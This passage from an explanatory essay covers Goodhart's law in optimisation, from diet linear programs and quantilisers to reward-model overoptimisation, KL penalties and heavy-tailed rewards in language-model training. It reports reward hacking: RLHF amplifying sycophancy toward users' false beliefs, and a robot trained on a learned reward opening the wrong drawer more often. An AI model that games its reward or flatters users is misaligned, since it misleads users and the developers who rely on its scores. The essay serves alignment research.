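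The theorem fits some of the earlier cases better. Taste and variety in a diet cost money, and they can change independently of calories and vitamins. A program that minimised only the cost of an adequate diet would not choose a more expensive one to improve them.

For a formula that is merely too simple, a more useful result needs no theory of resources. Let p be within ε of u at every option the program can choose. If x̂ is the program's choice and x* is the best option, then

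u(x̂) ≥ p(x̂) − ε ≥ p(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

The program loses at most 2ε. With up to four cloves of garlic, ε is 0.077, so the loss can't exceed 0.154. With up to ten cloves, ε is 41.5, and the resulting bound of 83 is useless.

### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) study programs that act over many steps. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are feature totals like Abbeel and Ng's, but with a separate feature for every state-action pair. The weights are the rewards for those pairs, so the model can represent any reward that depends on the state and action, however curved. The possible frequencies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program like Dantzig's diet, with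 an optimum at a corner.

Suppose a household robot is always in the same state and can tidy, cook or wait. The proxy pays 2 for tidying and 1 for cooking, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. Waiting earns nothing. The robot starts by choosing at random and then changes its policy in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | Tidy | Cook | Wait | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
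| Random start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boundary | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot replaces waiting with tidying, which raises both rewards. Once it no longer waits, it has reached the boundary of the polytope. It can then raise the proxy only by replacing cooking with tidying, which lowers the true reward.

The general rule treats each reward as an arrow in the space of frequencies, ignoring any part that no policy can affect. While the path is inside the polytope, true reward rises if the two arrows are less than 90° apart. At a boundary the path bends, and true reward can fall if the angle between the arrows is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the boundary. In the example these angles are 60° and 30°. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never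 increases along the path of fastest ascent. The path bends further from the proxy's direction as it continues, so true reward becomes more likely to fall.

They tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. In each environment, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make a series of proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which covered 30,400 data points. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the program gave more weight to the distant future. The number of available actions had a large effect, but the number of states made no clear difference. The 19.3% depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a real designer's proxy will fail.

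### Early stopping

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The program should stop before any step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

Optimising past that point would lower at least one reward within the angle θ. Of the policies along the path, the one where the program stops has the highest worst-case true reward.

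Once the household robot reaches the boundary, it gains proxy reward half as fast as before. Since sin 30° is one half, the rule stops it there if θ is above 30°. With the correct value of 60°, it stops with a true reward of 1.33. A designer who was sure the angle was at most 20° would let it continue, and its true reward would fall to 1.00. But if the proxy was correct, stopping at the boundary earns 1.67 instead of the available 2.

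In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it also sacrificed a good deal of true reward. Average losses ranged from about 10% in the randomly generated problems, where half of the runs lost almost nothing, to 44% in grids with a cliff, where the typical loss was over 40%. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall matters more than performance. They also suggest collecting more information about the true reward at the stopping point, then reducing θ and continuing.

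The rule depends on θ, which has to cover options that nobody has tried. If each whole number of cloves is an action, the angle between the garlic cubic and the true utility is 1.4° for pots with zero to four cloves. For zero to ten cloves it is 111.5°, so the two point in broadly opposite directions. If the analyst used the 1.4° angle, the rule would never stop the program before ten cloves.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally that some gap between a developer's intention and a trained system's behaviour is inevitable, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of that gap. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. The garlic example supports their premise about the breaking point, but anyone who can't locate that point also can't tell whether a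 proposed limit is low enough.

### When the extreme choice is right

Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some extreme choices only look like failures. For example, a robot might be able to spend its time in a left square or a right square. One possible reward gives 1 for each turn on the left, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot thinks the left reward is 51% likely to be the true one (the figures are illustrative). Over 100 turns, it can expect 51 if it stays on the left, but at most 50 if it divides its time equally, because it may lose turns crossing. Its best choice is therefore to stay on the left throughout, even though the two rewards are almost equally likely.

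Armstrong points out that someone who favours the right square could have agreed to this beforehand, even though it looks like an example of Goodhart's law. If they didn't know which reward would be more likely, they would prefer an even chance of all 100 turns to a guarantee of slightly under 50.

If returns diminish, so that each reward is the square root of the turns spent in its square, the robot's best plan is instead to spend 52 turns on the left and 48 on the right. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes because they know their own values have diminishing returns. Nobody thinks a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is as good as a balanced one. If values were linear and the robot's beliefs were sound, people would have no reason to fear extreme outcomes.

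He lists four conditions for not worrying unduly. The robot should average over the possible rewards instead of picking the most likely one. The ideal reward must be among the candidates and must not be penalised for being complicated. The candidates must be on a common scale, and they must reflect any diminishing returns. He considers the second condition the hardest to ensure.

The garlic example shows why the models need a common scale. Suppose an analyst assigns a probability of 1% to the original cubic and 99% to the version that stays constant beyond four cloves. If the limit is 100 cloves, the cubic predicts a utility of 114,050 at 100 cloves, so the average utility there is over 1,100 and the program chooses 100. If the analyst first rescales both models to run from 0 to 1, the program chooses two cloves unless the cubic's probability is above about 17%. Armstrong warns that every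 standard way of rescaling introduces some distortion.

One commenter objected that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong shape could cause a milder version of the same problem, because candidates whose returns diminish slowly would also dominate the average. Armstrong proposed rescaling those too.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits optimisation without requiring a known bound on the proxy's error. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in 2016. It starts from a distribution of options that people trust, such as their ordinary actions. It ranks these options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

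Let c(x) be any harm that the proxy ignores, with c(x) never below zero. Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining option by at most 1/q, so

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

If ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001, a quantiliser with q = 1% has an expected harm of at most 0.1. This bound holds for every harm function c, including those that measure harms nobody has thought of. A maximiser has no such guarantee, because it may always pick the one option that causes the harm.

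Suppose a record of 1,000 pots of soup includes 10 in which somebody mistakenly put ten cloves. The other 990 are divided equally among nought, one, two, three and four cloves. The quantiliser ranks them with the garlic cubic:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of ten cloves | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2% | 2.30 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.42 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.35 |
| 5% | 20% | 2.19 |
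| 1% | 100% | 0.96 |

The chance of a ruined pot is exactly as high as the guarantee allows, since the cubic ranks the ten-clove pots first. Moderate selection still helps because the two-clove pots come next. The guarantee doesn't specify the best q, which depends on how many of the trusted pots are mistakes. A quantiliser also can't choose anything outside the trusted distribution, so it can't produce a better soup that nobody has made.

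Repeated use can weaken the protection. If harms add up from one decision to the next, the factor stays at 1/q. But some harms come only from a particular combination of choices. Over ten separate decisions with q = 10%, the probability of a given combination can grow by a factor of 10¹⁰. Choosing a whole ten-step plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trusted distribution of ten-step plans.

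## Reward models for language models

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit the model to those choices. They then use the reward model's score as the objective. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on average.

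The score is a weighted sum of features, like the flat-hunter's, but no analyst picks the features. In the usual design, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the developer takes a pretrained language model, removes the output layer that predicts the next word, and puts a single linear readout in its place. The network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a vector φ(x, y), and the score is

r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y)

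where η lists the readout weights. The vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Training usually adjusts the whole network along with the readout, so the comparisons shape the features as well as their weights. All the curvature is inside φ, and it is much harder to inspect than an x³ term.

### How large the score can get

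The garlic cubic was wrong by an enormous amount because x³ outgrows the other terms. Neural networks mostly don't behave like this. Many are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so it eventually becomes a straight line in any direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves, for two-layer networks under an idealised model of training, that predictions quickly become linear outside the training range. The same happened in its experiments with networks of other depths and widths.

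Suppose a network has learned the garlic curve up to four cloves and continues in a straight line at its slope there, −0.3 per clove. At ten cloves it predicts 0.2, while the true value is 0.96 and the cubic predicts 42.5. If the data had stopped at one clove, where the slope is 1.2, the network would predict 12.8 at ten cloves. That is badly wrong, and a program would still add garlic up to the limit, but the error grows in proportion to the distance from the data instead of the cube of that distance.

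Language models also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector of activations to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. With one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the expected prediction stays within a finite bound for every input. In tests on small networks fitted to a sine wave, a line and a parabola, the predictions of ordinary networks continued in a straight line outside the data, while those of normalised networks levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training finds the weights, because the paper also shows that some weights fit the data equally well but give unbounded predictions despite the normalisation.

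If the normalisation comes immediately before the readout, a simpler argument applies. Suppose it scales the k features so that their squares average at most 1. The vector φ then has a length of at most √k, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|r(x, y)| ≤ ‖η‖ × √k

With 4,096 features, no text can score more than 64 times the length of η. Open model families such as Llama and Qwen normalise their features just before the output layer, so a developer who replaces only that layer gets a bounded score. These models also multiply each normalised feature by a learned constant, which can be treated as part of η. The largest AI companies publish little about their current reward models, so I can't say with confidence that those scores are bounded too.

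A bounded score can still put the options in the wrong order. Passing the garlic cubic's scores through an S-shaped curve would keep them between 0 and 1, but ten cloves would still rank first. In best-of-n sampling, the likely failure is therefore a bad answer that wins by a modest margin, without an absurd score to alert anyone. The size of the scores matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers usually weigh the score against a penalty.

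### What a KL penalty can hold back

The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model π has moved from the original model π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it is large if π often produces outputs that π₀ almost never would. Training then maximises

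average reward − B × KL(π‖π₀)

where B is the weight of the penalty. The best π, if there is one, has a simple form, which Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, also use:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) e^(r(x)/B)

Each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. Lowering B makes the factor steeper.

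Take a single trait x of the answers that has a standard normal distribution under the original model, so that π₀(x) is proportional to e^(−x²/2). If the reward is wx, the exponents add up to

−x²/2 + wx/B = −(x − w/B)²/2 + constant

The optimised trait therefore stays normal with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean moves from 0 to w/B. There is an optimum however small B is.

If the reward is wx², the sum of the exponents is −(1 − 2w/B)x²/2. The mean stays at 0 and the variance changes to 1/(1 − 2w/B). With w = 1:

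| Penalty weight B | Variance of the trait | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 8.5 |
| 2 or less | No optimum | – |

At B = 2, a normal distribution with variance v has an average reward of v and a penalty of v − 1 − ln v. The difference, 1 + ln v, increases without limit as the trait spreads out. In general, there is no optimum once 2w/B reaches 1.

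With a reward of wx³ and any positive w, there is no optimum, however heavy the penalty, because wx³/B eventually outgrows x²/2. Suppose a program usually samples from the original distribution but, with a small probability p, samples from a normal distribution centred on a distant point t. This adds wp(t³ + 3t) to the average reward and at most pt²/2 to the KL divergence. If w = 1 and p = t^(−2.5), the average reward grows without limit as t increases, while the penalty shrinks to zero. At t = 100, one answer in 100,000 is extreme, the average reward rises by 10, and the divergence is at most 0.05. At t = 10,000, one answer in ten billion is extreme, the average reward rises by 100, and the divergence is at most 0.005.

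Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general for heavy-tailed rewards. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding s shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

e^(ts) × P(X > s) → ∞ for every t > 0

The cube of a normally distributed trait x is heavy-tailed because the probability that x³ exceeds s shrinks roughly as exp(−s^(2/3)/2), which is slower than any exponential in s. The square is not heavy-tailed, since the probability that x² exceeds s shrinks roughly as exp(−s/2).

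The reward is the sum of true value and error. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, but are no better than it. If both parts are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. The heavy-tail theorem shows only that the useless policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow. They also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice.

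They then measured the tails of the score distributions for two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. The best string was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

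This is decent evidence that those two models lacked the cubic's problem, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. It also fits the argument about normalisation. No reward model with a limited context window can strictly be heavy-tailed, because it can receive only finitely many texts, but its scores may still look heavy-tailed over the range a search can reach, and that is what matters in practice.

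### An answer that is too long

Light tails are not enough to prevent harm. Suppose a chatbot's answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and let x be the number of standard deviations by which an answer exceeds the average. People want thorough answers, but only up to a point, and the true value of an answer is

1.06x − 0.02x³

The straight line that best fits this over the chatbot's ordinary answers is exactly x. It has a correlation of 0.999 with true value, and between 100 and 500 words it is never off by more than 0.04. With x as the reward, a KL penalty of weight B raises the average length by 1/B standard deviations:

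| Penalty weight B | Average length (words) | KL divergence | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 1.84 |
| 0.25 | 700 | 8 | 4 | 2.72 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 0.125 | 1,100 | 32 | 8 | −2.24 |

True value peaks at about 710 words and falls below its starting level at about 1,010. Optimising a proxy past the point where true value starts to fall is called overoptimisation. The proxy's only fault here is a missing x³ term, whose effect was too small to notice at ordinary lengths. The example has no noise, bias or heavy tails.

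Higuchi and colleagues analyse the same danger for a two-layer network that must learn which direction in a high-dimensional input determines the reward, then fit a curve along that direction. Lowering B makes more reward available but also amplifies the network's mistakes, so only a limited range of B is safe. The range shrinks further if the fit emphasises regions chosen using an imperfect proxy. They assume that the true rewards are polynomials with an upper limit, which excludes the rewards discussed above that had no optimum. The analysis is purely theoretical and covers inputs far simpler than text.

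### Measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plotted how the true score rises and then falls as real language models are optimised against a proxy reward model. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the true score would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. The models belong to the GPT-3 family and are several generations old, but later work still builds on the two curves the researchers fitted.

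With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows

R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. (It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the start.)

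Best-of-n sampling has a built-in limit on over-optimisation because its KL divergence grows slowly with the number of answers, n. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 answers and return to zero at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. It also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the amount that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

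Gao and colleagues proposed the parabola after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 before they ran that experiment. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not overoptimise sooner.

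Ordinary independent noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because the score would then keep rising, as true value did with the noisily scored flats. Nor can biased labels, because the labels agreed perfectly with the gold model. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, as in the length example. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the proxies' errors were larger on outputs outside their training data. A small proxy can also score ordinary answers wrongly, and optimisation would select for those errors too.

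They use answer length to illustrate both possibilities. Longer answers might be better within the training data but not beyond it, or length might never have mattered and informative answers just happened to be longer. The second case is causal Goodhart, and it can start at 310 words. A developer could tell the two cases apart by padding answers of ordinary length with empty sentences and asking people to compare them with the originals. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where people wanted short ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity among the surface traits that optimisation amplifies because they correlate with high scores, even though they don't cause success.

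A newer experiment asks how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. (A plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

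Their theory involves no extrapolation. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed value, and a comparison gives information only about the answers in it. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, or very slightly more in the version they prove. So a limit of this form can arise just because the comparisons cover few answers, without any curve bending in the wrong direction. But the formula gives only the height of the peak. It doesn't explain the decline after the peak, which is where extrapolation would cause harm.

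### Mistakes about familiar outputs

Some failures under optimisation involve outputs that the original model already produced. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. If training reaches the KL-penalised optimum, the share of endorsing answers changes by

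Cov(g, e^(r/B)) / E[e^(r/B)]

with both terms calculated under the original model. If optimisation is weak, the share rises when endorsing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. If it is strong, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Say that 30% of the original answers endorse the belief and every correction scores 1. Among the endorsing answers, 98% score 0 and 2% score 5, for an average of only 0.1. Then:

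| Penalty weight B | Share of endorsing answers |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 30% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 96% |

A developer who tested only the mild setting would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues trace the higher rewards to people's preference for answers that agree with them, which the reward model learns. In their experiments such reward gaps were common, and the direction of the gap predicted whether sycophancy rose. This problem differs from the one with long answers. The reward model may predict the labellers' choices well, but those choices were a poor guide to the truth, so a reward model that extrapolated better beyond its data would not help.

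The second example comes from robots whose reward model takes camera images as input. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. Training against a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator reported whether the task was complete, the same training raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6. On a physical robot, training against Robometer raised wrong-drawer openings from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

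Robometer had passed the usual test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time on the initial robot's attempts. But in most of those failures, little happened. Robometer scored successes above attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Because those attempts scored far above the typical attempt, training made them more common.

The initial robot already opened the wrong drawer about one time in seven, so optimisation could find this mistake among behaviours the robot already produced. (Robometer's own training data may have included few such attempts, in which case extrapolation could be why it scored them so highly.) Before further training, Luo and colleagues used the explanation to predict that an outcome would become more common if it scored higher than the outcomes it could replace. In a task where the robot stacks cubes, they examined three layouts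 and predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not raise it in the other two.

None of these experiments isolates extrapolation in a reward model. Doing so would require comparing the model's errors on outputs inside and outside its training data, at similar scores and with labels known to be correct.

### Remedies in training

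The KL penalty is the standard protection. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved. The penalty made training stop sooner, much like early stopping, but did not improve the answers at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. In the length example, B = 0.25 is nearly ideal and B = 0.125 fails badly, but the developer could not tell this from comparisons between answers of 100 to 500 words. Measuring distance can also miss the problem entirely. Luo and colleagues found that robots trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the initial policy as robots whose training did not spread the failure.

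Another approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, or to subtract a penalty when they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which such ensembles reduce overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others whose title says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The garlic cubic shows one way they can fall short. Suppose five analysts each fit a cubic to their own four readings, with errors of 0.1. At ten cloves, the lowest of their five predictions averages about 17, still far above the 2.5 of the best pot. With exact readings, all five would predict 42.5. An ensemble detects mistakes through disagreement between its members, and models with the same form and the same data may disagree too little to reveal them.

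Measures of uncertainty based on the features, such as leverage, have the same weakness. Aouad and colleagues mention a result by Zhu and others that, when rewards are linear in known features, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover enough. In the length example, the reward isn't linear. If 10,000 people rated one answer each, with errors of 1, the fitted line's standard error at 1,100 words would be 0.08, but its actual error there is 9.8. Normalised networks add another difficulty because their feature vectors all have roughly the same magnitude, so the features of a very strange text may not be far from those of the data.

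Bounded rewards solve the problem of the missing optimum. If a developer caps the reward x³ at 27, its value three standard deviations out, the penalised objective has an optimum for every B. But at B = 2, about three quarters of the answers at that optimum lie beyond three standard deviations, compared with one in 740 before optimisation. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap discards information when true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards gets the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one. They argue for bounded or light-tailed rewards on theoretical grounds and did not test them in training.

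A targeted correction can work very well when the developer knows what the flaw is. Luo and colleagues rescored each attempt on edited images that put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original position. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked like one where nothing happened. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer failure by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's report. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. Both corrections require that someone has noticed the failure and can detect it automatically.

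Developers need less foresight if they optimise in stages, as in Box's experiments, collecting comparisons of the new outputs and refitting the reward model after each stage. In the length example, a line fitted to the original answers has a slope of 1. The slope is 0.76 if the line is refitted when answers average 500 words, and 0.04 at 700 words, so the pressure towards longer answers nearly disappears just before true value peaks.

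Gao and colleagues calculate from their curve for reinforcement learning that splitting a distance d into k rounds with new comparisons adds βd log k to the final gold score. They didn't run the experiment, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The formula can't hold for very short rounds, and the noise they associate with α would remain. Collecting more comparisons on the original model's outputs helps less. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the limit on the possible gain by less than 3%. If the labellers like to be told they are right, new comparisons will only teach the reward model that preference again.
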